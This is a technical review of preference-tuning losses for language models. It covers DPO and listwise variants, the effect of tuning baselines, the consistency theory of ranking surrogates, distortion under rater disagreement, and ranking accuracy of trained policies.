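They also compared ways of choosing pairs for DPO from eight responses. Comparing the best response with each of the other seven worked better than comparing it only with the worst. Using all 28 pairs gave no significant further improvement. They attribute the gain to a wider range of rejected responses, since a policy may learn little from a very poor one. This agrees with evidence from Xiao and colleagues that the worst response is often not the best one to reject.

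The 2026 cross-lingual study by Lee and colleagues also used a lambda loss, but it provides less evidence about graded labels because its gains were chosen by hand and did not measure how good each response was.

### What happens when the baselines are tuned

*The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur* (Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods for training on single pairs, four with pairwise losses and four with pointwise ones. The researchers tried at least six values of $\beta$ for each method, usually with several learning rates, and compared the best results. The experiments took about 651 GPU-days in total.

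The table shows GPT-4 win rates on Reddit summaries and length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval 2. The models are Llama 3.2 3B and Llama 3.1 8B.

| Method | Type | Summaries, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2% | 11.43% | 26.82% |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4% | 11.24% | 28.18% |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6% | 10.56% | 27.65% |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2% | 10.67% | 28.25% |
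| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6% | 10.36% | 23.15% |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8% | 10.33% | 23.21% |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4% | 10.62% | 23.19% |
| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2% | 10.63% | 20.82% |

On the 8B model, the pairwise methods scored 5.1 points higher on average than the pointwise ones, but differed from one another by only 1.4 points. The four pairwise methods took the top four places, which would have a 1 in 70 chance of happening if the eight methods were split into two groups of four at random. On the 3B model, the average gap was just 0.5 points, and a pointwise method produced the best summaries. On mathematics tests, the two groups also differed little at 7 billion parameters, but the pairwise methods did clearly better at 14 billion.

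Gorbatovski and colleagues' explanation for this is that a model may score every response to one prompt higher than every response to another. This doesn't affect a pairwise loss, because adding a constant to both scores leaves their difference unchanged. A pointwise loss also pushes the model to correct the average score for each prompt, which takes up capacity it could use to tell responses apart. In simulations with very small neural networks, pointwise losses did worse only when the network was large enough to start correcting these averages but too small to do both tasks fully. The explanation is plausible but hard to test on real models, because nobody can say in advance which combinations of model and task fall in this middle range.

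The choice of score had no consistent effect. SimPO's score resembles DRPO's, since it uses the average log-probability per token and a margin. Once tuned, SimPO beat DPO by 0.8 points on the 8B model but trailed it by 0.9 on the 3B model. Zhou and colleagues fixed $\beta$ at 0.1 for DPO and LiPO-λ in their dialogue experiments, so part of their new score's advantage may come from a poor choice of $\beta$ for the older one. Tuning can easily make a difference that large. When Gorbatovski and colleagues added an adjustable $\beta$ to ASFT, its result on the 8B model improved by 8.3 points, more than the average gap between pairwise and pointwise methods.

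Results for Mistral 7B trained on UltraFeedback show how a weak baseline can inflate a gain. Zhou and colleagues report length-controlled win rates of 15.1% for DPO, 25.3% for LiPO-λ and 26.5% for DRPO. Their DPO figure is identical to one that Jin and colleagues took from an earlier paper, so it probably comes from another team's model. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned DPO for the same base model and dataset, it scored between 22.5% and 24.5%. Against those scores, LiPO-λ's lead shrinks from 10 points to about 1 to 3, though the comparison is inexact because the two teams used different training procedures and started from different fine-tuned models. On MT-Bench, another chatbot test, Zhou and colleagues found almost no difference, with scores of 7.3 for DPO and DRPO and 7.4 for LiPO-λ.

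Search researchers have had the same problem. *Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) collected a decade of results on shared test collections, published at two leading conferences. Dozens of papers reported improvements, many of them statistically significant, yet there was little sign that search had improved overall. The baselines were often worse than the median system from the competitions that had produced the collections, so a significant improvement over them showed little. Only a handful of new methods beat the best competition systems. The paper recommended regularly comparing new results with the best earlier ones, and its authors built an online database to make this easier. For preference tuning, this would mean comparing a new loss with the best known DPO result for the same model and data.

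Gorbatovski and colleagues did not test listwise losses, so their study doesn't show whether lambda weights help. It does show that differences of a few points between losses are hard to interpret without tuning. This is a concern for Liu and colleagues' results because they used a single $\beta$ throughout.

### Comparisons, grades and the loss

Training on a list can help because it provides more comparisons per prompt, because the labels include grades, or because the loss treats the list as a whole. The next table separates these effects using results from Liu, Jin, Zhou and their colleagues. It shows changes in win rate, in percentage points, as judged by PaLM 2 for Liu's team and by GPT-4 for the others. The numbers are only a rough guide because they come from different benchmarks and some share data.

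| Change | Number of comparisons | Range | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| From DPO on one pair to DPO on all pairs | 4 | 2.4 to 8.6 | 4.8 |
| From DPO on all pairs to LiPO-λ | 7 | 1.0 to 6.8 | 1.6 |
| From DPO on all pairs to ListMLE | 13 | −3.8 to 6.0 | −1.1 |

Using more comparisons produced the largest typical gain. However, training on all pairs also used two to four times as many responses per prompt, and in Zhou and colleagues' experiment most of the responses came from a larger model. A fairer test would train DPO on one pair per prompt, with enough extra prompts to match the total number of responses. If DPO then did equally well, the advantage would come from more data rather than from lists.

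LiPO-λ beat DPO applied to all pairs in all seven comparisons, so lambda weights probably help. The gain was usually small, and grades may not explain all of it, because the weights also depend on the policy's current ranking. ListMLE and DPO on all pairs use the same order without grades, so comparing them shows the effect of a listwise loss alone. ListMLE did better in only 5 of 13 comparisons, so a listwise loss on its own seems to add nothing.

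A team with graded lists should therefore start with DPO, comparing the best response with several others, and tune $\beta$ and the learning rate. It can then test whether lambda weights improve on that baseline, giving both methods the same responses and equal tuning. The largest model in these experiments had 14 billion parameters, so a team training a much larger one should repeat the comparison.

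## Checking whether minimising the loss gives the right order

Experiments can compare losses only on the models and datasets that someone has tried. Theory can address a more basic question: with unlimited data and perfect training, would minimising the loss put the responses in the right order? A surrogate loss with this guarantee is consistent. Let $R_\phi(f)$ be the average surrogate loss of a scoring function $f$ and $R(f)$ its true ranking error, with stars marking the lowest possible values. Consistency means that

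$$R_\phi(f_n)\to R_\phi^*\quad\text{implies}\quad R(f_n)\to R^*$$

The logistic loss used in DPO is consistent for a model that can judge every pair separately. It can be inconsistent for a model that must give each response a single score, because people's preferences don't always fit a set of scores. Most of the known failures are small or need unusual data, but they show that the choice of which responses to compare can change the order that training produces, even if raters' preferences stay the same.

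### A wrong order from clean data

In *On the Consistency of Ranking Algorithms*, Duchi, Mackey and Jordan (2010) measured ranking error by the share of judgements that a ranking contradicts. Finding the best ranking by this measure is NP-hard in general, so unless P = NP, no loss that a computer can minimise efficiently will find it for every dataset.

They therefore also studied easy, low-noise data. One item's lead over another is the share of all comparisons in which it beat the other, minus the share in which it lost to the other. Data are low-noise if, whenever item 1 leads item 2 and item 2 leads item 3, item 1's lead over item 3 is at least the sum of those two leads.

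For example, suppose that 100 comparisons of three items turn out as follows.

| Outcome | Number |
|---|---|
| 1 beats 2 | 25 |
| 1 beats 3 | 50 |
| 3 beats 1 | 24 |
| 2 beats 3 | 1 |

Item 1 leads item 2 by 25, item 2 leads item 3 by 1, and item 1 leads item 3 by 26, so the data just qualify as low-noise. The right order is 1, 2, 3. The next table shows the scores that minimise the logistic loss, with item 1's score set to zero.

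| Item | Comparisons | Wins | Net wins | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 75 | +51 | 0 |
| 2 | 26 | 1 | −24 | −3.26 |
| 3 | 75 | 24 | −27 | −0.79 |

The fit puts item 3 above item 2, although item 2 won the only comparison between them. More data in the same proportions would not change the scores. Nearly all the evidence about items 2 and 3 comes from their comparisons with item 1, of which item 2 lost all and item 3 won about a third. The share of all comparisons in which item 2 beats item 3 would have to rise from 1% to about 11% before the fit put item 2 ahead.

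Duchi and colleagues proved that this can happen with any convex pairwise loss, including RankSVM's hinge loss. A convex loss is bowl-shaped, so training cannot get stuck in a local minimum.

The right order contradicts 24% of the judgements, and the fitted order contradicts 25%. The difference is small only because judges rarely compared items 2 and 3. If users later had to choose between those two, they would always pick the wrong one by following the scores.

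The error arises because the data do not fit the Bradley-Terry model. If 1 always beats 2 and 2 always beats 3, the model implies that 1 always beats 3, but 3 beat 1 in 32% of their comparisons. When the model does hold, uneven comparisons do much less harm. Han, Luo and Xu (2026), in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs*, prove that the fit then recovers the true scores as the number of items grows, even if some pairs are compared far more often than others, as long as no pair's chance of being compared is too low.

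Comparing all three pairs equally often would have corrected the order in this example, even without assuming the Bradley-Terry model. Equally frequent comparisons also give the right order for low-noise data in general, because the logistic fit then sorts items by wins minus losses.

### Repairing the loss or the data

Duchi and colleagues also found a loss that is consistent on low-noise data. In its simplest form, with a constant $\nu>0$, it is

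$$\sum_{i\text{ beats }j}(s_j-s_i)+\frac{\nu}{2}\sum_i s_i^2$$

The first part of the loss rewards a higher score for the winner of each comparison, and the second keeps the scores from growing without limit. At the minimum, each item's score is proportional to its net wins. In the example, item 2's −24 is slightly higher than item 3's −27, so the order is right.

They tested this loss on 100,000 film ratings, turning each user's ratings into pairs and weighting each pair by the difference in rating. Its error was 1.3 to 1.8 percentage points lower than that of the hinge and logistic losses, depending on the amount of training data. With 160,000 training pairs, for instance, its error was 0.461, compared with 0.474 for the other two. The gain was modest but steady, though they tested only one dataset with a simple linear model.

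Three years later, in *The Asymptotics of Ranking Algorithms* (2013), Duchi, Mackey and Jordan proposed changing the data instead, by combining all the judgements for a query before fitting the scores. Averaging many people's partial preferences shows how the population compares all the items. This suits a search engine, which receives the same query many times, but it is less useful for preference datasets with only one judgement per prompt.

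Researchers disagree about how much the negative result matters. *Statistical Consistency of Ranking Methods in A Rank-Differentiable Probability Space* (2012) points out that pairwise methods work well in practice, and argues that the result depends on assumptions about the data. In *Quantifying Learning Guarantees for Convex but Inconsistent Surrogates*, Struminsky, Lacoste-Julien and Osokin (2018) more usefully measure how inconsistent a loss is. An inconsistent loss offers no guarantee below some level of error, but it may still be the better choice if it gets close to that level with much less data or computation than a consistent loss.

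### Consistency with ranking metrics

The right order also depends on the metric. Suppose every judge gives document A a grade of 2, while half give document B a 3 and half give it a 0. The table uses the usual gain of $2^l-1$ for a grade of $l$. The last column divides each judge's gains by the best DCG possible under that judge's grades, as NDCG does.

| Document | Average grade | Average gain | Average normalised gain |
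|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 3.0 | 0.67 |
| B | 1.5 | 3.5 | 0.39 |

DCG is highest when B is ranked first, but NDCG is highest when A is. When a judge gives B a zero, the best possible DCG is only 3, so misplacing A loses a larger share of it. Training a model to predict gains with squared-error loss is therefore consistent for DCG but not for NDCG, which requires the model to predict normalised gains.

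Ravikumar, Tewari and Yang (2011) proved in *On NDCG Consistency of Listwise Ranking Methods* that several common listwise losses are inconsistent with NDCG, and showed how to repair them. The repaired losses produced better rankings on real datasets. *Learning Scoring Functions with Order-Preserving Losses and Standardized Supervision*, by Buffoni, Calauzènes and colleagues, describes a class of losses that developers can adapt to a given metric. When a reward model supplies one fixed label per response, as it often does in preference fine-tuning, there is no disagreement between judges to average, so DCG and NDCG favour the same order.

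Simple losses can also be consistent when raters label each item separately. Dembczyński, Kotłowski and Hüllermeier (2012), in *Consistent Multilabel Ranking through Univariate Loss Minimization*, show that a pointwise logistic loss then minimises pairwise ranking error. If each label is either good or bad,

$$P(A\text{ good},B\text{ bad})-P(A\text{ bad},B\text{ good})=P(A\text{ good})-P(B\text{ good})$$

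so it is enough to estimate how often raters call each item good. Pointwise losses nevertheless did worst in Liu and colleagues' experiments with language models. Consistency describes the limit of unlimited data and a fully flexible model, and a consistent loss can still do badly short of that limit.

For some metrics, no convex loss is guaranteed to give the best order when minimised. *On the (Non-)existence of Convex, Calibrated Surrogate Losses for Ranking* (Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari, 2012) proves this for average precision and expected reciprocal rank, two common search metrics. Expected reciprocal rank assumes that users read from the top and stop at the first satisfying result. A search scores 1 if they stop at the first result, 1/2 at the second and 1/3 at the third.

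Suppose 60% of people who search for "mercury" want the planet and 40% want the metal. The candidates are two equally good pages about the planet and one about the metal. The best order puts the metal page between the two planet pages and scores 0.80, while putting both planet pages first scores 0.73.

Either planet page could go on top, so two opposite sets of scores are equally good. If a convex loss treats the planet pages alike and is lowest at both sets, it must also be lowest at their average, which gives all three pages the same score. Minimising the loss therefore does not determine the order.

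This example also illustrates a result in *On Ranking via Sorting by Estimated Expected Utility*, where Usunier and Calauzènes show that whenever some convex loss is consistent, a regression loss is too. When regression is not consistent, every consistent loss has local minima for some data, and the best scoring function may have to be discontinuous. Here the two planet pages may be nearly identical, yet one must score above the metal page and the other below it. A chatbot that shows one answer avoids this difficulty, but users of one that offers several drafts might want the drafts to differ in the same way.

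### Predicting each pair separately

In DPO, the logistic loss, the single score per response and the neural network could each cause a wrong order, so it helps to test them one at a time.

Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, start with the loss. They allow a predictor $f(x,y,y')$ to give any number to any pair, with no requirement that the numbers come from scores. If $\eta$ is the probability that raters prefer $y$ to $y'$, the logistic loss is lowest at

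$$f^*(x,y,y')=\log\frac{\eta}{1-\eta}$$

This is positive exactly when most raters prefer $y$, so the loss is consistent. They also bound the accuracy lost when training stops short of the minimum. If $L$ is the average loss and $P$ the accuracy,

$$P^*-P(f)\le\sqrt{2\,\big(L(f)-L^*\big)}$$

An average loss within 0.005 of the minimum guarantees accuracy within 10 percentage points of the best possible, and a loss within 0.0002 guarantees accuracy within 2 points. Wills and colleagues note that these are standard results about the logistic loss, applied to DPO. Accuracy here is measured by ordering responses by DPO's implicit score, not by how likely the policy is to write them.

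In the three-item example, an unrestricted predictor would learn that item 1 always beats item 2, that item 2 always beats item 3 and that item 1 beats item 3 in 68% of meetings, so it would get all three pairs right. The inconsistency that Duchi and colleagues found therefore comes from combining the loss with a single score per item.

### When a single score is not enough

Differences between scores must add up. If response 1 scores 0.4 above response 2, and response 2 scores 0.4 above response 3, then response 1 must score 0.8 above response 3. Wills and colleagues measure how far preferences break this rule by going round a triangle of responses:

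$$\mathrm{curl}=f^*(y_1,y_2)+f^*(y_2,y_3)+f^*(y_3,y_1)$$

The curl is zero for every triangle exactly when the preferences fit the Bradley-Terry model. The triangle-curl, $\mathcal I$, is the average squared curl over random triples of responses.

Preferences can have a clear order and still break the rule. Suppose raters prefer 1 to 2, 2 to 3 and 1 to 3, each by 60 to 40. This would happen if 80% of the ratings were coin flips and the rest were correct. Each lead is 0.405 in log-odds, so the curl is 0.405 + 0.405 − 0.405 = 0.405. Under Bradley-Terry, the lead of 1 over 3 must equal the sum of the other two leads, so 1 would have to beat 3 in 69% of comparisons. The table shows how closely scores can match these preferences when raters see each pair equally often.

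| Pair | Raters preferring the first | Prediction from fitted scores |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 60% | 56.7% |
| 2 and 3 | 60% | 56.7% |
| 1 and 3 | 60% | 63.3% |

Minimising the loss gives the right order but inaccurate probabilities. If raters had preferred response 3 to response 1 by 60 to 40, the preferences would form a cycle with a curl of 1.22, and the best fit would give all three responses the same score.

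Wills and colleagues prove that if the scoring model is flexible enough, the extra logistic loss is at most about $\mathcal I/24$. If the true and predicted probabilities all stay away from 0 and 1, the extra loss is also at least a fixed multiple of $\mathcal I$. A larger network cannot remove the extra loss, because it comes from the preferences themselves.

This is a lower bound on the loss, not on the number of wrongly ordered pairs. In the 60–40 example, the loss stays above its minimum even though every pair is in the right order. A high curl is therefore a reason to check the order, but does not prove that it is wrong. The theory also assumes that no response always beats another, so it does not cover the three-item example above.

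Wills and colleagues leave a practical estimator of triangle-curl to future work, and no one has built one yet. A developer can get some of the same information by training a second model that takes both responses as input and predicts which one is preferred. If this model is no more accurate than an ordinary reward model on new pairs, giving each response a single score probably isn't what limits accuracy.

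### A negative theorem for neural networks

The consistency results so far assume a predictor or scoring function that can take any form, but a real network with limited training can represent only some functions. In *Mind the Gap*, Mohri and Zhong (2026) ask whether a model whose loss is close to the minimum for its class also has a ranking error close to the minimum for that class. They prove that, under their assumptions about neural networks, the standard losses offer no useful guarantee of this.

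Their proof uses one pair of responses so similar that every model in the class gives them nearly the same score. Suppose the largest gap any model can produce is 0.01, and raters always prefer the second response. The best model has a logistic loss of 0.688. A model that scores both responses zero has a loss of 0.693, only 0.005 higher. But Mohri and Zhong treat a tie as ranking the first response higher, so the model that scores both zero is wrong every time. As the largest possible gap shrinks towards zero, so does the difference between the two losses, but that model's error stays at 100%.

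The result depends on how far apart the models can score two responses. Suppose the labels contain no mistakes and the model class can score the preferred response in every pair up to $m$ higher than the other. A wrongly ordered pair has a loss of at least $\log 2$, while the best model's loss on each pair is $\log(1+e^{-m})$. The table shows what share of pairs a model could order wrongly if its average loss is within 0.01 of the best in the class.

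| Largest possible gap, $m$ | Extra loss from a wrongly ordered pair | Largest share in the wrong order |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.005 | 100% |
| 0.1 | 0.049 | 21% |
| 1 | 0.380 | 2.6% |
| 2 | 0.566 | 1.8% |
| 4 | 0.675 | 1.5% |

The guarantee is useless for near-identical responses but quite strong for those that the model can separate by 1 or more. If near-identical responses made up 3% of the data, the argument in the proof could explain at most 3 percentage points of error.

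The paper's summary overstates the theorem by claiming that the ranking error can stay high even when the loss falls to zero. Every wrongly ordered pair adds at least 0.693 to the total loss, so an average DPO loss of 0.1 means at most 14% of the pairs are in the wrong order. The theorem applies when the loss is close to the lowest the model class can reach and that minimum is high.

The theorem also requires a limit on the gap a model can put between the scores of a pair. A scoring network with unrestricted weights has no such limit, because doubling the weights in its last layer doubles every gap. Mohri and Zhong use this kind of scaling to prove that DPO is consistent on a finite dataset if the labels are error-free and a model can fit them.

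In practice, training briefly or training few parameters limits the gaps. The responses that remain nearly tied are then likely to be close copies, and choosing the wrong one usually does little harm. The exceptions are texts where a tiny change matters, such as a proof with one wrong sign.

### Adding a margin

Mohri and Zhong's remedy is a margin, a minimum lead that the preferred response should have. If every model in the class separated every pair by at least $m$ in implicit score, the excess ranking error would be at most the excess loss divided by $m$, apart from terms for what the class cannot fit. But a network whose output changes continuously cannot prefer A for some inputs and B for others without passing through a tie. They therefore put the margin $\gamma$ into the loss instead:

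$$-\log\sigma(s_w-s_l-\gamma)$$

This does not solve the problem in their proof, because their bound for the new loss has an extra term that grows when the model cannot reach the margin. For the pair with a largest gap of 0.01 and a margin of 1, the two parts of the bound are 0.006 and 0.994, which add up to 1, so the bound still allows an error of 100%.

Mohri and Zhong's preferred method, structure-aware DPO (SA-DPO), sets a larger margin for responses that differ more in meaning:

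$$\gamma=\tau\,\Delta(y_w,y_l)$$

Here $\Delta$ is a distance between the responses, such as one minus the cosine similarity of their embeddings, and $\tau$ is a constant. Shrinking the margin for similar responses is sensible, because a fixed margin would force the model to treat two paraphrases as different. But it also makes SA-DPO almost the same as DPO on near-identical responses, which are the only ones for which the negative theorem matters much.

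The table shows how often each method ordered new pairs correctly, averaged over five training runs. SimPO uses a fixed margin. The UltraFeedback results come from Llama 3 8B and the Argilla results from Qwen2.5 7B.

| Test pairs | DPO | SimPO | SA-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| UltraFeedback, dissimilar responses | 76.6% | 78.0% | 79.0% |
| UltraFeedback, similar responses | 71.6% | 72.2% | 73.4% |
| UltraFeedback, hardest similar responses | 59.0% | 65.0% | 70.0% |
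| Argilla, dissimilar responses | 77.4% | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Argilla, similar responses | 72.7% | 73.3% | 74.6% |

SA-DPO's written answers also beat DPO's in 58.5% of comparisons by an automatic judge. The gains of about two points in most rows are consistent across runs, but tuning the baseline can produce differences of that size. The gain of 11 points on the hardest pairs is harder to explain, since the margin should be smallest for those pairs. If those pairs all belong to the similar half, as their label suggests, SA-DPO did slightly worse than DPO on the rest of that half.

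In another test, on 100 pairs of near-synonymous responses, DPO's training loss stalled at 0.17 while SA-DPO's fell to 0.003. The relaxed margin cannot explain this difference, because reducing the margin to zero turns SA-DPO into DPO, and SA-DPO's loss is never lower than DPO's for the same policy.

When the possible gaps are limited, Mohri and Zhong also recommend losses that rise more steeply for wrongly ordered pairs. With a margin of 1 on Anthropic's dialogue data, accuracy was 71.6% for DPO, 94.5% for a squared loss and 99.7% for a cubed hinge loss. Human raters agree with one another far less than 99.7% of the time, so that figure probably reflects memorised labels. A steep loss also gives mislabelled pairs more influence.

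Margins do not fix the older problem either. Duchi and colleagues proved that convex pairwise losses with a margin can also be inconsistent on low-noise data, and the three-item example comes from that proof. Adding a margin of 1 to the logistic loss changes the fitted scores to 0, −4.20 and −1.33. This widens the gaps but leaves item 3 above item 2, because a margin cannot make up for preferences that do not fit a single score. The result does not contradict Mohri and Zhong's bounds, because their terms for what a class of models cannot fit account for the error.

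### Raters who disagree

Even if every rater follows the Bradley-Terry model individually, the pooled choices of raters with different tastes generally do not. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, study what a single fitted score then represents. Suppose a developer draws both responses in each pair independently, choosing response $y$ with probability $\mu(y)$. Let $p(x\succ y)$ be the share of choices in which $x$ beats $y$. At the lowest logistic loss,

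$$\sum_y\mu(y)\,p(x\succ y)=\sum_y\mu(y)\,\sigma(s_x-s_y)$$

The left side is $x$'s average win rate against a randomly drawn response, and the right side rises with $x$'s score. The fit therefore ranks responses by average win rate. This is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule that gives a candidate one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. In the three-item example, item 1 was by far the most common opponent, so the fit ranked items 2 and 3 by how they did against item 1.

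Minimising Duchi and colleagues' consistent loss ranks responses by net wins. This gives the same order as the Borda count when every response appears equally often, so the loss treats disagreement between raters in much the same way as the Borda count.

Suppose 55% of users rank three answers A, B, C and the other 45% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
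|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 55% | 55% | 55% |
| B | 45% | – | 100% | 72.5% |
| C | 45% | 0% | – | 22.5% |

If the developer samples the answers equally often, B gets the highest fitted score, although a majority prefers A to either alternative. If A and B are equally common and C makes up less than 10% of the sample, A gets the highest score instead. The developer can therefore reverse the order of A and B by sampling more of C. Choosing rejected responses for preference training is partly a choice about how often to sample each answer.

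B may well be the better answer, since every user ranks it first or second. To judge such cases, Gölz and colleagues assign each user a utility between 0 and 1 for each answer. A user prefers $x$ to $y$ with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u_x-u_y))$, where a larger $\kappa$ makes choices less random. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility any policy could reach to the average utility the method achieves.

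Some distortion is unavoidable, because comparisons do not fully reveal how strongly people feel. For example, suppose $\kappa=5$ and 65% of users value A at 0.5 and B at 0.2, while the other 35% value A at 0 and B at 1. A wins 53% of comparisons, but its average utility is 0.33 and B's is 0.48. The minority has a much stronger preference, but each user can choose B only once per comparison.

Nash learning from human feedback models how often each answer beats each other answer, instead of fitting scores. It then looks for a policy that does as well as possible in the worst case, which means winning at least half the time against every allowed policy. In the example with three answers, that policy always writes A. If preferences form a symmetrical cycle, it writes each answer a third of the time. Training is more complicated because it must find the equilibrium of a two-player game instead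 of maximising a reward.

With no limit on how far the policy can move from the reference policy, the distortion of Nash learning is

$$\frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

With one comparison per user and many possible answers, no method can guarantee a distortion below this number. The distortion of RLHF is at most the square of this number. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis, which assumes a fully flexible policy.

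| $\kappa$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Distortion of Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | Over 99.9% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

RLHF's true worst case is always higher than Nash learning's, and for large $\kappa$ it is at least about twice as high. The two methods have similar guarantees when choices are fairly random.

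RLHF can do far worse when the policy must stay close to the reference policy. Suppose $\kappa=10$ and nearly all users value A at 0.1, B at 0 and C at 1, but one in 3,000 values B at 1 and both A and C at 0. B beats C in 0.038% of their comparisons, and A beats C in 0.029% of theirs. Most comparisons involve C, so the fitted scores put B above A. The reference policy almost never writes C, and the policy can't move far enough from it to write C often. It therefore writes B, although A's average utility is about 300 times higher than B's.

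Gölz and colleagues use cases like this to prove that RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with $\kappa$, while the guarantee for Nash learning stays the same. But in this example, C has to appear in the comparisons about 5,000 times as often as A or B. Gölz and colleagues do not know whether distortion this large can occur when the compared responses come from the reference policy. A developer who compares responses from the model being tuned is therefore probably much safer than these bounds suggest.

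RLHF's distortion has no upper bound, even for a fixed $\kappa$, when the two responses in a pair are not drawn independently, for example when the best of several samples is paired with the worst. Chatbot leaderboards such as LMArena face the same issue because they fit Bradley-Terry scores to votes and show new and highly ranked models more often. Gölz and colleagues warn that a leaderboard's order can depend heavily on which models it pairs.

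Distortion describes the worst case, so the Borda count can still do better than Nash learning in some cases. In the example with three answers, suppose users value their first choice at 1, their second at 0.5 and their third at 0. Nash learning chooses A, which has an average utility of 0.55. With equal sampling and no limit on how far the policy can move, RLHF chooses B, which averages 0.73.

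## What changes when the model writes answers instead of ranking them

DPO can rank every training pair correctly by implicit score and still produce a model that writes worse answers than before. A policy's probabilities sum to one and depend on shared parameters, so training on two responses also changes the probabilities of others, and DPO's loss does not measure those changes.

Several fixes reduce the problem, but each has a drawback. The most direct is to train the policy on the quality of the answers it writes. This has the best theoretical support but has proved hard to optimise.

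### Two policies with the same loss

Suppose a prompt has only four possible responses, and raters have compared two of them. The table shows the reference policy and two policies that DPO training could produce.

| Response | Reference policy | Displaced policy | Separate-score policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.17 |
| Rejected | 0.30 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| Unjudged A | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0.42 |
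| Unjudged B | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

In both trained policies, the odds of the preferred response against the rejected one have risen from 1:3 to 5:6, so both still write the rejected response more often. With $\beta=0.1$, the preferred response now leads by 0.092 in implicit score. The DPO loss has fallen from 0.693 to 0.648 for both policies, so it doesn't distinguish between them.

In the displaced policy, the preferred response is half as likely as before, and response A has gained all the probability the pair lost. Whether users benefit depends on how good A is, which nobody has judged. Wills and colleagues point out that both responses can lose probability even when their ratio moves the right way. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) shows this in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model trained on Anthropic's dialogues.

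DPO would produce the separate-score policy if each response had its own adjustable score, as in a simple ranker. Training would then raise the preferred response's score and lower the rejected one's by the same amount, which can never make the preferred response less likely. The displaced policy therefore can't result only from the requirement that probabilities sum to one; the responses must also share parameters.

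### How often policies rank pairs correctly

Ranking accuracy is the share of preference pairs in which the policy gives the preferred response the higher probability. In the example, both trained policies rank the pair wrongly, although their implicit scores rank it correctly.

*Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (Chen, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) found that most of the tuned models it tested had a ranking accuracy below 60% on common preference datasets. The table shows the results on AlpacaFarm. The ideal is the median accuracy that perfect training would reach over a range of $\beta$ values. Length normalisation uses the average log-probability per token.

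| Model | Raw accuracy | Raw ideal | Length-normalised accuracy | Length-normalised ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B DPO | 42% | 99% | 54% | 98% |
| Tulu 2 DPO 7B | 42% | 99% | 53% | 97% |
| Gemma 7B IT | 40% | 93% | 54% | 73% |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 40% | 99% | 53% | 97% |

The ideal comes from the exact solution to the RLHF objective. If a share $\alpha$ of raters prefer $y_w$, perfect training gives

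$$\frac{\pi^*(y_w\mid x)}{\pi^*(y_l\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\left(\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When 70% of raters agree and $\beta=0.1$, the odds of the preferred answer should rise about 4,800-fold, enough to correct most mild errors in the reference policy. The ideal is somewhat generous because unanimous raters would imply infinite odds, so Chen and colleagues used a share just below 1 in those cases.

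Real training stops far short of this. Chen and colleagues proved that if the reference policy favours the rejected response by $c$ in log-odds, DPO ranks the pair correctly only once its loss on that pair reaches

$$-\log\sigma(\beta c)$$

In the four-response example, $c$ is $\log 3$, so with $\beta=0.1$ the loss must fall to 0.640. Both trained policies have a slightly higher loss, 0.648. The loss must fall to 0.313 if $c$ is 10, and to 0.007 if $c$ is 50. Gaps that large are common for long responses, because small differences add up over hundreds of tokens.

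They also trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B on Anthropic's dialogues. For Pythia, when validation loss was lowest, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the pairs that the reference policy ranked wrongly. It had mostly increased the margin in pairs that were already ranked correctly. Accuracy improved much further only after the model began to overfit.

Later measurements vary more. In *AMaPO*, Deng, Feng and Lei (2025) tuned four Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B models with DPO. DPO's accuracy was 53–56% on RM-Bench, which varies the style of good and bad answers, and only 13–19% on the Hard comparisons. On new pairs from UltraFeedback, the training dataset, DPO reached 65–82% and SimPO 78–84%. So policies can learn to rank pairs like those in their training data, but still fail when a worse answer has the more elaborate style. The two sets of figures may not be directly comparable. DPO scored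 about 90% on RM-Bench's Easy comparisons, where the better answer is usually longer, so Deng and colleagues probably adjusted for length.

Low raw accuracy is not always a fault. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a 200-token answer is $2^{100}$ times less likely than a 100-token one, however much better it is. When a pair comes from other models, the policy may also be very unlikely to write either response, so their order hardly affects users. Chen and colleagues use ranking accuracy to study training and don't recommend it as a measure of quality.

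### When DPO and RLHF disagree

DPO's authors derived it from the RLHF objective, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, argue that the two methods share a goal only under a condition. Let $\delta$ be the log-odds of the preferred response against the rejected one, and $\Delta r$ the difference in their rewards. The best RLHF policy satisfies

$$\delta^*=\delta_{\mathrm{ref}}+\frac{\Delta r}{\beta}$$

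If the reference policy favours the rejected response strongly enough, $\delta^*$ is negative, and even the best RLHF policy favours that response. In the four-response example, suppose 60% of raters choose the preferred response, so that $\Delta r=0.405$. With $\beta=1$, the best RLHF policy writes the rejected response twice as often as the preferred one. With $\beta=0.1$, it writes the preferred one 19 times as often. RLHF is working as designed in both cases, and the results differ because the KL penalty is stronger in the first.

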